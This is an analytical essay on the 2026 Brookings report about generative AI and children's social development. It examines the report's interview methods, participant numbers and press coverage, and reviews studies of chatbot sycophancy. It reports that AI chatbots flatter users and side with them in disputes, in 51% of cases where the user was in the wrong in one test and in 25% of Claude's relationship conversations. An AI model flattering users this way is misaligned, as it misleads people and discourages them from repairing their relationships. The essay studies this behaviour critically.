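# The Brookings report of January 2026 on AI and children's social development

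## The report and what it says about social development

*A New Direction for Students in an AI World* is a report on children and generative AI that the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, published on 14 January 2026. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new text, images, sound or code on request. The report examines its effects on people under 18 and concludes that the risks currently overshadow the benefits. One of the six risks it names is that generative AI can hold back social and emotional development, which is how children learn to form relationships, understand others, manage feelings and recover from setbacks. Journalists covered this risk within days, and some presented it as a finding that AI in schools is already damaging children's social skills.

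The five authors are Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim. Winthrop directs Brookings' Center for Universal Education, which carried out the study. Karim was a first-year student at the University of Virginia and appeared on stage at the launch with Winthrop and the technology journalist Kara Swisher (Brookings, 2026).

### Why Brookings ran a premortem

The center set up its Global Task Force on AI in Education in September 2024, during the United Nations General Assembly meetings in New York. Its members came from governments, international bodies, teacher organisations, philanthropy, business, and networks of students and families. A month later the center explained its reasons in *The world needs a 'premortem' on generative AI* (2024), where much of the argument is about phones. When Apple released the iPhone in 2007, students gained a cheap way onto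 the internet, and enthusiasm drowned out parents' and teachers' worries about distraction. Years later, people were talking about inattentive classes, depression and anxiety, much of which Brookings blamed on phones. The center did not want to wait another five to ten years to find out what generative AI does to children.

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project will go wrong and asks in advance how. As Brookings describes the exercise on the task force's page, team members imagine that it is 2035 and their project has failed. They suggest causes, discuss how each might come about and sort them into groups. Then they work back to the present, pick out the most serious risks and decide what to do about them now. In a similar way, the task force asked what risks generative AI might pose to the education of children and young people and, assuming those risks, what anyone could do today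 to prevent them while keeping the benefits.

A premortem exercise is good at producing a long list of possible failures, but it doesn't estimate how likely each one is or how many children it has already affected. The center began its premortem exercises in December 2024 and spent much of 2025 gathering further material from interviews and consultations with about 500 people in 50 countries, a review of more than 400 studies, and a Delphi panel, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. The starting question was still what could go wrong. In the slides presenting the study, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues write that they wanted to start a conversation and "not be the definitive word on AI's impact".

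### The claim

The same slides list all six risks as things AI "can" do: undermine students' cognitive development, impede their social and emotional development, degrade trust in education, threaten students' safety, erode their autonomy by making them dependent, and deepen inequality.

The report's second risk is that "AI can impede students' social and emotional development". The report divides this risk under five headings: worsening mental health concerns, "artificial and addictive intimacy", a reshaped social fabric of learning, emotional manipulation, and increased loneliness. Evidence that children have one of these problems does not show whether they have the others. None of the headings is specifically about social skills, and a lonely child may have good social skills but nobody to use them with. *AI's future for students is in our hands*, a Brookings commentary on the report,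 is more direct and blames AI companions for "hindering social skill development".

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. The definition includes use because a teenager can confide in ChatGPT as easily as in a product sold for the purpose. In its *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services saw no meaningful policy distinction between the two, reasoning that the risks come from the underlying technology and its design features. Burns and her co-authors use "generative AI" more broadly. Their slides also cover lesson-planning tools for teachers, adaptive learning programs, general chatbots, assistive technology for disabled students and administrative systems. When they write that "AI" can impede social development, they are mostly referring to children talking freely with chatbots, and hardly at all to teachers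 using AI to produce worksheets.

NPR's story on the report, which Michigan Public carried as *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says*, quotes a fuller statement of the claim. The people the researchers asked were deeply concerned that AI use, particularly the use of chatbots, "is undermining" students' emotional well-being and their ability to build relationships, recover from setbacks and stay mentally healthy. The verb is in the present tense this time, but the passage describes what people fear.

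### Two premises about how children develop

The Brookings report is a study of education, and it covers social development because its first premise is that "Children's learning is fueled by social relationships", as quoted by AVID Open Access, a site of resources for teachers. According to the official summary, which Brookings also published in Chinese as *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), cognitive, social and emotional abilities grow together and support one another. A child needs language and self-control to deal with other people, and a child who can manage frustration pays attention for longer and gives up less easily. Relationships also motivate children and make learning meaningful. This reasoning draws on a 2004 paper by the National Scientific Council on the Developing Child, an American body, and on the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who described children's development as the product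 of the settings they grow up in.

If the premise holds, harming children's social development also harms their learning. A student who cannot bear correction will get less out of a mathematics lesson, however good the lesson is. A speaker from the center made the same point at a Brookings event in May (Brookings, 2026), saying that "learning is a social activity" and that it goes badly for a child who does not trust the teacher, cannot get along with classmates or cannot take feedback in front of a class.

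The second premise is that schools, besides teaching subjects, are where children learn to see things from another person's position, work together and settle their differences. In its recommendations brief, also titled *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026), Brookings adds that in virtually every country school is one of the most common places for children to meet, in person, people from outside their own family and neighbourhood. Brookings hopes they come away with empathy, respect and tolerance. On this view, a quarrel over a group project is part of a child's education, and software that lets the child avoid the quarrel removes that part.

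The summary's third premise is that new technology does not improve schools merely by being introduced. Alongside it, the report cites a 2024 working paper by Ronak Jain and Samuel Stemper on 2.5 million 15-year-olds in 82 countries. As 3G mobile internet spread between 2000 and 2018, the students' scores in mathematics, reading and science fell, and so did their social connections and sense of belonging. This precedent is worth taking seriously, but it concerns phones and the mobile internet. Chatbots, which reply to their users, may do more damage, less damage or damage of a different kind.

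Decades of research support the two developmental premises, which establish that a loss of social skill would matter a great deal, even to a school that cares only about exam results. However, developmental theory cannot show whether chatbots cause such a loss.

### The version in the press

Futurism's *New Study Finds AI in Schools Is Undermining Kids' Social and Intellectual Development* is the clearest example of the popular version of the report. The technology site says that, because chatbots are always available and at times sycophantic (tending to agree with and flatter the user), "kids aren't learning appropriate social skills from chatbots" for dealing with difficult situations. The caption to the top picture says that children who use AI at school become "dumber and meaner".

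Taken literally, the sentence about social skills is mild, because children who do not learn these skills from a chatbot can still learn them from their friends. It is alarming only if the chatbot replaces time with friends, or if habits picked up from it harm their friendships. Under that headline, however, most readers will take the sentence to mean that children have lost something, that AI in school caused the loss, and that researchers have measured it. Brookings' own wording is weaker on all three points, though not always by much.

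On the report's web page, Brookings states that AI can benefit or hinder students "depending on how it is used", and ties the danger to overreliance. Futurism and FOX 13 News dropped this qualification. The FOX 13 story, *New report on student AI use finds more risks than benefits*, said that students' present use of AI "crumbles emotional skills". Other outlets kept the qualification. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that AI "can arrest" social and emotional development, and the education news site The 74 used the authors' own wording, "can impede", in a story that Piedmont Exedra ran as *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education*.

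The journalists who wrote "is" had some basis for it in Brookings's own statements. Brookings's task force page refers to "the damages it has already caused". Winthrop told The 74 that young people who spend a lot of time with AI companions are "de-skilling" in basic human interaction. In a Brookings podcast, *Do AI's risks outweigh the benefits for students and schools?* (2026), she told Swisher that AI is "really changing how kids are relating to each other". A reporter who had listened to the interviews but not read the slides could reasonably have used the present tense. The cautious wording is still the better guide, because it allows for differences between one child's use and another's.

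Futurism's headline is most misleading about the setting. The authors set out to examine AI both inside and outside school, and Brookings's commentary lists "unsupervised out-of-school use" among the sources of the threat. In the blog post *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*, Mutantfrog, a high school teacher, quotes a sentence from the report that places the overuse and misuse of AI "both in and, increasingly, outside the classroom". Winthrop goes further in the podcast, tracing the risks to what she calls "wild west" use, often out of school, in which a child deals directly with a chatbot and no adult knows what comes up. She told Education Week that such use is "wide", meaning open-ended and without a teacher's structure, and that children often use AI companions outside school, as Vilcarino (2026) reported in *The Risks and Rewards of AI in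 School*. She attributes the benefits to narrow use, with checked content and sound teaching around it. "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are," said one member of the task force's steering committee, whom the authors quote on a slide.

If Winthrop is right that AI companions affect children mostly at home, banning chatbots from lessons would leave most of that effect in place. Schools are involved mainly because AI creates mistrust over whether students did their own homework and whether teachers marked it themselves, which is a separate concern from flattering chatbots.

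The report offers more evidence of concern than of measured harm. In their slides, Burns and colleagues list their methods as interviews, focus groups, consultations, a literature review and Delphi panels. None of these tests a child's social skills before and after a year of using chatbots. Teachers see many children, and their worries may well be right, but they cannot easily tell whether a chatbot made a pupil worse at friendship or the pupil turned to a chatbot because friendships were already going badly. Brookings acknowledges in its summary that rigorous studies following students over time are still scarce. Its summary, slides and commentary contain no equivalent of the word "meaner".

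The report is partly to blame for the confusion about its findings. William Penuel, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, reviewed it for the National Education Policy Center, which announced the review as *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026). He valued the report's breadth, but found that it does not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type, so readers can draw divergent conclusions from it. That seems to be what happened. *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools* (2026), from the newsletter fitzyhistory, concluded from the 164-page report that the benefits of AI in education remain largely theoretical "while the harms are already here". The research on social development, at least, is too limited to support that conclusion. A later Brookings review of publications on children and AI from 2020 to 2025 found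 that only 5.26% looked at effects on how children form relationships and attachments.

Brookings' material describes four ways AI could harm children's social skills, and researchers can test each one separately. Chatbots that agree with and flatter their users could leave children with little practice at being contradicted. AI companions, which Fortune (2026) described as a simulation of friendship that requires no negotiation or patience, could take up hours that children would otherwise spend with other people. Instant, effortless help could deprive children of the small failures through which they learn to recover from larger ones. Finally, Brookings (2026) warns in a tip sheet that students who turn to AI instead of a teacher or classmate could weaken the trust on which learning depends.

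## Who was interviewed and what they said

The Brookings team spent most of 2025 asking people about children and AI. In its summary, Brookings explains that the researchers concentrated on the first-hand experience of children and the adults around them because the field was young and nobody had a clear picture of how schools were using the technology. Much of the report's material on social development therefore comes from interviews with teachers, parents and students. Its value depends on who these people were and how the team counted their answers.

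### From the first interviews to the draft

According to the timeline on Brookings' slides, interviews, focus groups and consultations ran from January to September 2025, Delphi panels took place between June and August, and the steering committee commented on a draft in September. The timetable on Brookings' task force page is slightly different, with interviews continuing into October and drafting starting only then. In both versions, the team was working out its findings while still talking to people. Interview researchers often do this so they can follow up unexpected themes, but it means later interviews are no longer an independent check on earlier ones.

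The team interviewed 226 people: 117 teachers, 68 students and 41 parents. (The slide gives the number of parents as "41.2", presumably 41 with a stray footnote mark, since 41 brings the total to 226.) The team also held focus groups with 71 experts and consulted 232 "stakeholders", which can mean anyone with an interest in the subject. The task force's page mentions policy leaders, technology developers, funders and researchers. Unless the consultations included many more children, students made up about 13% of all participants.

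The last group consisted of 21 education leaders and AI specialists who served on the Delphi panels. In each round, every expert answers alone. The researchers then show everyone the spread of opinion and ask again, so that members can keep or change their view. Because the answers are anonymous, well-known experts have less influence than they would in a meeting. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study Part I* describes the purpose as forming a consensus on a complex topic. The quality of that consensus depends on what the experts know, and in 2025 few of them can have had good data on how chatbots affect a child's friendships.

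The team also reviewed "over 400 articles and studies", according to Brookings's slides. On the report's web page, Brookings writes "over 400 studies", although an article may contain no original research.

Social development seems to have grown in importance as the work went on. The task force's page lists the dangers of using AI badly as disengagement, weaker critical thinking, wider inequality, and a loss of resilience and agency. The list does not mention friendship. By the spring of 2025, the subject had come up often enough for the center to devote a webinar to it, Brookings Institution's *The AI Generation* (2025), held on 6 May. Winthrop said in her opening that children's socialization was "one of the big themes" to come out of research that the team was midway through. Her guests were Isabelle Hau of the Stanford Accelerator for Learning, the law professor Gaia Bernstein, and Drew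 Barvir, whose company Sonar Mental Health uses AI to help human staff answer students' messages. Hau and Bernstein both worried that AI companions would replace human relationships.

The timing suggests that the theme came from the participants rather than the researchers. But the Delphi panels and about half of the interview period were still to come, and interviewers tend to ask more about something they already consider a big theme. The summary and slides do not include the interview questions, so their readers cannot tell how many people raised social harm unprompted.

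### Why the total is 505

The four groups add up to 550 people, but Brookings gives a total of 505. On its slides, Brookings calls this "505 participations", which suggests that someone who gave an interview and later joined a focus group would count twice. Counted that way, the total should be 550. In its summary, Brookings refers to 505 respondents. If these are separate people, the difference of 45 must come from people who took part more than once. The summary also attributes the 505 to interviews, focus groups and consultations, and lists the Delphi panel separately. If the panel is left out, the difference is only 24.

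Leaving out any one of the four groups does not produce 505 either. Some people were probably counted in more than one group, since a task force will naturally consult the same experts again, but Brookings does not confirm this in the summary or on the slides. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion about children.

Some accounts of the study make it sound bigger or more uniform than it was. ProFuturo's *Learning in the Age of Cognitive Delegation* describes more than 500 interviews and focus groups, but 505 was the number of participants. NPR's story, which the Boston station GBH also carried, attributes the concern about children's relationships to "survey responses", which might suggest a questionnaire. The corresponding sentence in the report, as quoted in AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study Part III*, begins "Study participants worry". Brookings also surveyed 303 teachers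 in the United States and India, but fitzyhistory cites that survey for how teachers use AI (only 3% did not). It had too many respondents to be part of any of the four groups.

### How people were chosen and answers sorted

Brookings gives the participants' roles and the number of countries they came from. It does not explain in its summary or slides how the team found them, how many came from each country, how old the students were or what languages they spoke. If the 68 students were spread evenly over the 50 countries, there would be one or two from each. The center works with partners in more than 70 countries and may well have recruited through them. If so, the sample would lean towards schools and families already in touch with an education organisation, and perhaps already interested in AI. Still, the international range is a strength, because most commentary on AI in schools draws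 on the United States alone.

Researchers usually turn conversations into percentages by coding them, which means reading each transcript, marking every passage about a given risk and counting the marks. Careful readers can disagree about how to classify a remark, so good studies of this kind report how many people did the coding and how often they agreed. Neither figure appears in the summary or on the slides.

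The slides show that a different but equally sensible sorting could give social harm a noticeably larger or smaller share. Brookings lists "addictive intimacy" under social and emotional development, but puts a teacher's remark that "we are completely addicted" under dependence. It puts relationships between students and their peers under trust, which 16% of teachers called a significant concern, mainly because of suspicions over homework. A parent's fear that a child will trust AI more than the family appears under social and emotional development, even though "trust of AI over humans" is one of the headings under trust.

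### What each group said

The clearest figures on social and emotional harm come from The 74's story in Piedmont Exedra. Nearly one in five teachers worried about AI's influence on students' well-being, and 7% of students mentioned emotional harm from chatbots. Neither The 74 nor fitzyhistory, who describes the report's main chart in detail, gives the equivalent figure for parents or experts. The table compares the known figures with those for harm to children's thinking and for safety.

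| Group | Size | Harm to thinking | Social and emotional harm | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68 | 65% | 7% | – |
| Teachers | 117 | 44% | nearly 20% | 6% |
| Parents | 41 | 46% | – | 3% |
| Experts | 72 | 18% | – | 27% |

Harm to thinking was the most frequent concern in the study. Teachers raised it more than twice as often as social and emotional harm, and students about nine times as often. Headlines that gave equal weight to "social" and "intellectual" development therefore overstated the prominence of social harm in these two groups' answers.

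These accounts include no percentage for parents, but Brookings' slide on social and emotional development quotes one who asks when the family will sit down and really talk about what is happening. The parent says their son could come into direct contact with AI at any moment, and worries that he "might trust an AI platform more than me" and confide in it, especially when he has personal doubts. The parent is describing something that has not happened yet. Whether the boy will confide in his parents is also a separate question from whether he can make friends or settle a quarrel, since he could tell a chatbot everything and still get on well with his classmates.

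Other parents described what was already happening. In a passage that Mutantfrog quotes, the authors write that parents and teachers "confirm" that dependence on AI has already spread beyond schoolwork, with students reportedly using it for "everything", including relationships, life decisions and mental health support. "Confirm" is too strong, because much of what a teenager asks a chatbot is private, and an adult who knows about some of it may have seen only a striking case. According to Winthrop and colleagues, parents in the study were struggling with how to protect their children from the dangers while preparing them for life after school.

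The experts talked more about safety than about thinking, and one panelist warned that conversational AI simulates empathy. The experts' percentages are hard to compare with those for students, parents and teachers because the slides list the experts under focus groups and the other three under interviews. People in a focus group react to one another, so one remark about safety can easily prompt several more.

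Some of the adults also had regrets about an earlier technology. Mishra, a task force member who writes on educational technology, recalls in *An AI Premortem* (2026) that when social media arrived, educators, Mishra included, were busy working out how to use it in class and hardly considered what it might do to society or to vulnerable people's mental health. Someone with that experience has good reason to look hard for social harm from the next technology, but will probably also be quicker to expect it.

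### Do the percentages count people?

Press accounts treat the percentages as shares of people. Futurism's *Dumbed Down* reports that 65% of the students "surveyed" expressed concern about cognitive decline, which would be 44 of the 68. The teacher who writes fitzyhistory interprets the same 65% as the share of students who named harm to thinking as the primary risk. The figure could also be a share of all the remarks students made about risks. If they made 200 remarks and 130 were about thinking, the chart would also show 65%.

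The four known figures for teachers (thinking, social and emotional harm, trust, and safety) add up to about 85%, which leaves room within 100% for the two remaining risks, dependence and inequality. Most teachers would probably mention several risks in a long interview, so counting everyone who mentioned each one would give a total well over 100%. The chart therefore more likely shows each person's main risk, or each risk's share of remarks.

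Two of the figures do not correspond to any whole number of people. One parent out of 41 is 2.4% and two are 4.9%, so no number of parents rounds to the 3% for safety. Among the 72 experts, 19 would be 26% and 20 would be 28%, but the chart has 27%. The percentages therefore seem more likely to be shares of remarks than of people, though a few missing answers could also explain the mismatch (39 parents and 71 experts would fit). The report counts remarks in at least one other place, in a figure quoted by fitzyhistory for "teacher responses" on how teachers use AI.

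If the chart counts remarks, a single worried teacher can appear in it several times. A group that talks a lot about one risk also has a smaller share of its remarks left for the others. Excluding remarks about thinking leaves 35% of what students said, and a fifth of that concerns social and emotional harm. For teachers, the same calculation gives about a third. Teachers still raise the subject more, but the ratio falls from nearly three to one to less than two to one.

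If the chart counts people instead, only about five of the 68 students (7%) and about 22 of the 117 teachers (nearly one in five) mentioned emotional harm. If Brookings had drawn both groups at random, the 95% interval, a standard measure of how far chance could have moved a result, would run from about 3% to 16% for students and from 13% to 27% for teachers. The gap between the groups, about 11 points, could then be anywhere from about 1 to 20 points. It would have closed if eight more students had mentioned emotional harm.

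Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because there is no sign that Brookings chose its participants at random, and the way it found them could have shifted either figure by more than chance would. A commenter on fitzyhistory's post who had read the whole report also warned that some of the charts use very small samples.

### Why teachers and students differ

Burns and her co-authors offer two explanations for the gap, which The 74 presents as equally possible. Students may have had little to mention because they are not emotionally dependent on chatbots, or they may be dependent but lack "the self-reflective capacity" to recognise it and its effects on them.

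The students' other answers count somewhat against the idea that they lack insight. They were more willing than any group of adults to name harm to thinking, even though it reflects badly on their own habits, and fitzyhistory concluded that students are more self-aware than adults give them credit for. But a student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT knows they didn't write it, and has probably heard teachers complain about the practice for years. A child could recognize the harm to thinking and still miss a reliance on chatbots for comfort, which can grow gradually, feels pleasant and does not lead to a bad mark.

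Of the two explanations, I would give less weight to poor self-reflection, because it can account for almost any answer. If many students report emotional harm, their reports are taken as evidence that the harm is real, but if few do, the rest are assumed not to have noticed it. Student interviews cannot test this explanation unless researchers say in advance what would count against it.

The gap also has more ordinary explanations. As The 74 describes the findings, teachers worried about students' well-being in general, while students mentioned emotional harm from chatbots in particular, and more people will bring up a broader subject. Some students may also have been too embarrassed to tell an adult researcher about, for example, a chatbot girlfriend.

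Teachers see many children, so one in five teachers could be right to worry even if very few students were affected. If one student in a hundred were in visible trouble over a chatbot, about 22% of teachers with a class of 25 would have at least one such student.

Surveys of how students use AI do not settle the question. Briefly's *Classrooms embraced AI* summarises a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in which 42% of students said that they or someone they knew had used AI for mental health support, companionship or escape. Asking about "someone they knew" makes the question less embarrassing to answer, but dozens of students at one school can answer yes because of the same well-known case.

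The figures also vary widely with the question asked. At the May webinar, Winthrop cited what she believed was an American survey in which at least 45% of students used ChatGPT for advice on matters such as mental health and friendships. Bernstein then cited a study by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on technology, in which 18% sought advice on a personal issue.

Students can ask a chatbot for advice without depending on it. At the same event, Hau described research by MIT and OpenAI in which only a small portion of ChatGPT users showed strong emotional engagement. If the students Brookings interviewed resemble those users, most of them were not emotionally dependent on chatbots. That is a big assumption, because children's judgment and control of their feelings are still developing.

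To tell the explanations apart, researchers need measures that do not rely on a child's self-awareness. They could ask students about behaviour, such as whether they have tried and failed to cut down, rather than whether chatbots are harmful. They could also compare the answers with records of use and with what parents, teachers and classmates notice. If students are dependent without knowing it, the people around them should see signs that the students do not report.

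A more direct test would be to ask students how much they would miss a chatbot and then have them go without it for two weeks. Students who are dependent without knowing it should predict that they will hardly notice, as students who are not dependent would correctly predict, but they should turn out to be wrong. Self-reflection improves during adolescence, so if a lack of it explains the 7%, older students should report more emotional harm than younger ones who use chatbots in the same way. Sixty-eight students are too few for that comparison, particularly when they may come from dozens of countries.

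### Weighing different kinds of evidence

Penuel (2026), who spent 13 years directing evaluation research at a center for learning technology, objects in *NEPC Review* that the Brookings report does not systematically weigh its evidence by quality and type. A large, careful survey deserves more weight than a small, careless one, but even an excellent survey of how many teenagers use AI companions is the wrong type of evidence for how the companions affect them.

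Under the heading that AI can impede social development, Brookings' slides follow the parent's worry about a son confiding in AI with a Common Sense Media finding that one in three American teenagers like talking to an AI friend at least as much as to a human. Presenting them together makes them look like evidence for the same claim. Both are worth knowing, but one parent's fear about the future and a poll about what teenagers enjoy don't measure whether a child has become worse at dealing with people.

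The Brookings report was meant to start a conversation and did not promise a measurement. Its summary presents the findings as a first look at a future that has already begun, and says that new technical developments will certainly put some of the information out of date. Worried parents are a good source for that purpose, because interviews can reveal dangers that no researcher has thought to measure and show which dangers matter to the people who live with them. But the report also concludes that the risks currently overshadow the benefits. To judge that conclusion, readers need to know how much weight was given to parents' fears, teachers' observations and controlled studies.

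## How agreeable chatbots could leave children unpractised at disagreement

In the NPR interview that Michigan Public carried, Winthrop illustrates the danger of agreeable chatbots by imagining a child who tells one that washing dishes is annoying and that they hate their parents. She says the chatbot will probably reply, "You're right. You're misunderstood. I'm so sorry," while a friend would say, "Dude, I wash the dishes all the time in my house."

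The argument is that a chatbot sides with a child who brings it a quarrel. The child then doesn't hear the other side, feels less need to make up with the other person and gets no practice at doing it. If this happens often enough, real disagreement becomes harder to bear. Winthrop expects it to feel "very uncomfortable" for children who build their social skills largely with chatbots.

The theory is the opinion of one expert on the report's Delphi panel. In a passage that Futurism quotes, the panelist suggests that young people may be drawn to AI because it is "undemanding, frictionless, and always available", whereas relationships take negotiation, patience and an ability to tolerate discomfort. The panelist concludes that people learn empathy "when we misunderstand and recover", not when others understand them perfectly. Roytburg (2026) also quotes this line in *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting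 junk food for kids*.

Some children take personal problems to chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 12% of American teenagers turning to chatbots for personal support. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a third had talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". Neither figure shows how many of these conversations were about quarrels. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* recorded what young people typed into AI apps because little was known about how children actually use them.

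The appeal of chatbots to young people is easier to establish. Alison Lee, who studies how AI affects human connection, interviewed young people in December 2024. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's recorded panel discussion *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026), she said they liked AI because it didn't judge them and because nothing they told it had consequences, which may be what a child wants after shouting at a parent.

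### Why chatbots agree with their users

Sycophancy comes partly from the way companies train chatbots. After training a model to predict text, a company typically shows people two answers to the same question, asks them to pick the better one, and trains the model further to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. If people enjoy agreement, this training rewards agreement along with accuracy and clarity. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), which simulates a class with AI agents in place of students, cites earlier research that traces sycophancy at least partly to these preferences.

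People seem to enjoy flattery from chatbots. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 adults try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

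Users like flattery only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made a chatbot more sycophantic than usual, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. Chatbots may already flatter about as much as most adults like. If so, competition for users would make them neither much more sycophantic nor more frank.

A chatbot also has only the child's side of the story. A friend who has been to the house might know whether the child washes up once a week or every night for a family of eight, but a chatbot can't check. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users argued with its chatbot, Claude, more often about relationships than about other subjects (21% of conversations against 15%). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations when users argued, compared with 9% when they did not, so a determined child could probably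 persuade a chatbot to agree.

NPR describes the technology as inherently sycophantic and designed to reinforce users' beliefs. "Designed" implies intent, but much of the sycophancy is a side effect of training, and "inherently" is too strong if developers can reduce it.

### How often current models do it

Researchers measure sycophancy by giving chatbots situations in which agreement would be doubtful or wrong and counting how often they agree. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. They calculated an "action endorsement rate", the share of replies that explicitly approved of the user's action, excluding replies that neither explicitly approved nor explicitly withheld approval. An AI model sorted the replies, and the team checked its reliability.

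The test closest to Winthrop's example used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The team picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer is 0% by design. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, which is a poor record even without the human comparison.

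Users can rate sycophancy too. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) covers uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In one experiment, people rated chatbots built to flatter as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than chatbots built not to. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ; psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.) Adults can evidently recognise heavy flattery, but not always when it concerns their own quarrels. Cheng's participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

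Brookings finished its interviews in 2025, and the models have changed since then. Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do about something in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of the conversations about relationships. One common fault was agreeing outright that the other person was to blame after hearing only the user's account, as in the dishes example.

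Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems. When its researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user, it was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic is measuring its own product, gives no separate figures for young users, and cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

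Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time. But they looked only at first replies, and Anthropic's figures suggest that flattery becomes more common once a user starts arguing.

The 51% and 25% figures are not comparable, because Cheng's team chose cases where the user was in the wrong, while Anthropic looked at whatever people asked. But Claude did not flatter its users in three out of four relationship conversations, so Winthrop's prediction that a chatbot will "likely" side with the child is too strong for at least one widely used model in 2026. It may hold for others, particularly those sold as companions.

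### Does agreement discourage people from making up?

Cheng's team ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, with a mean age of 38. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table compares people who got approval with those who got disapproval.

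| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply presented as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effect, about half a point on a seven-point scale of willingness to repair the relationship (95% interval 0.22 to 0.75). When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This supports one step in Winthrop's argument, that the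 child doesn't hear the other side.

Neither a warm tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed these results. A friend who always takes the child's side could therefore do much the same harm as a chatbot. The friend in Winthrop's example is franker than many real friends, although Cheng's comparisons suggest that people are on average less ready to agree than chatbots.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they compare approval with disapproval. The live chat would have produced the same gap if the flattering chatbot had left people's willingness to apologise unchanged and the critical one had raised it by half a point. In that case, flattery would have done no harm. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann add that, without a group who talked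 to no chatbot, the study cannot show whether consulting one is worse than not asking for advice.

People's views of the disputes were also easy to shift. Cheng, Lee and colleagues wrote in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the same research, that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. An argument about washing dishes has low stakes too, so this limits how well the results apply to serious quarrels more than to everyday ones.

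Two follow-up studies share authors with the original, but neither repeats its comparison. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot, but had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make up with the other person. Everyone in the experiment used a flattering chatbot, so it cannot confirm that flattery makes people less willing to make up. If it does, and if children respond as adults do, telling children that chatbots flatter people will not protect them much.

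The chatbot in that experiment had instructions not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one. Ordinary chatbots have no such rule, and one that sympathises with a child over the dishes may then suggest talking to the parents.

The other follow-up, which Ibrahim and colleagues report in a footnote to their longer study, did use a neutral chatbot for comparison. Among 1,099 participants, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame and perspective-taking differ from willingness to apologise, but if flattery worked mainly by turning people against the other person, the experiment should have detected some of that effect. The result makes it more likely that part of Cheng's effect came from the critical chatbot encouraging apologies.

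Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice hardens people in their views. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Prompting the chatbot to be more flattering weakened this effect but didn't reverse it. Of 249 researchers asked in advance, 82.3% expected AI advice to move people further apart.

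Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, allow for it and still learn something from the rest. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning, which is consistent with experience teaching people to discount praise. A nine-year-old may not have learned to do that yet. None of the 30 tasks involved a personal quarrel, and someone choosing an investment is probably less hurt and more open to counterarguments than someone who has just fallen out with a friend.

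These experiments all tested adults. The closest study of children, *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), showed 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. One chatbot was warm and promised to be there for the student, while the other stated that AI has no feelings. Among those who expressed a preference, 67% of the adolescents chose the warm chatbot and 14% chose the other, compared with 53% and 29% of the parents.

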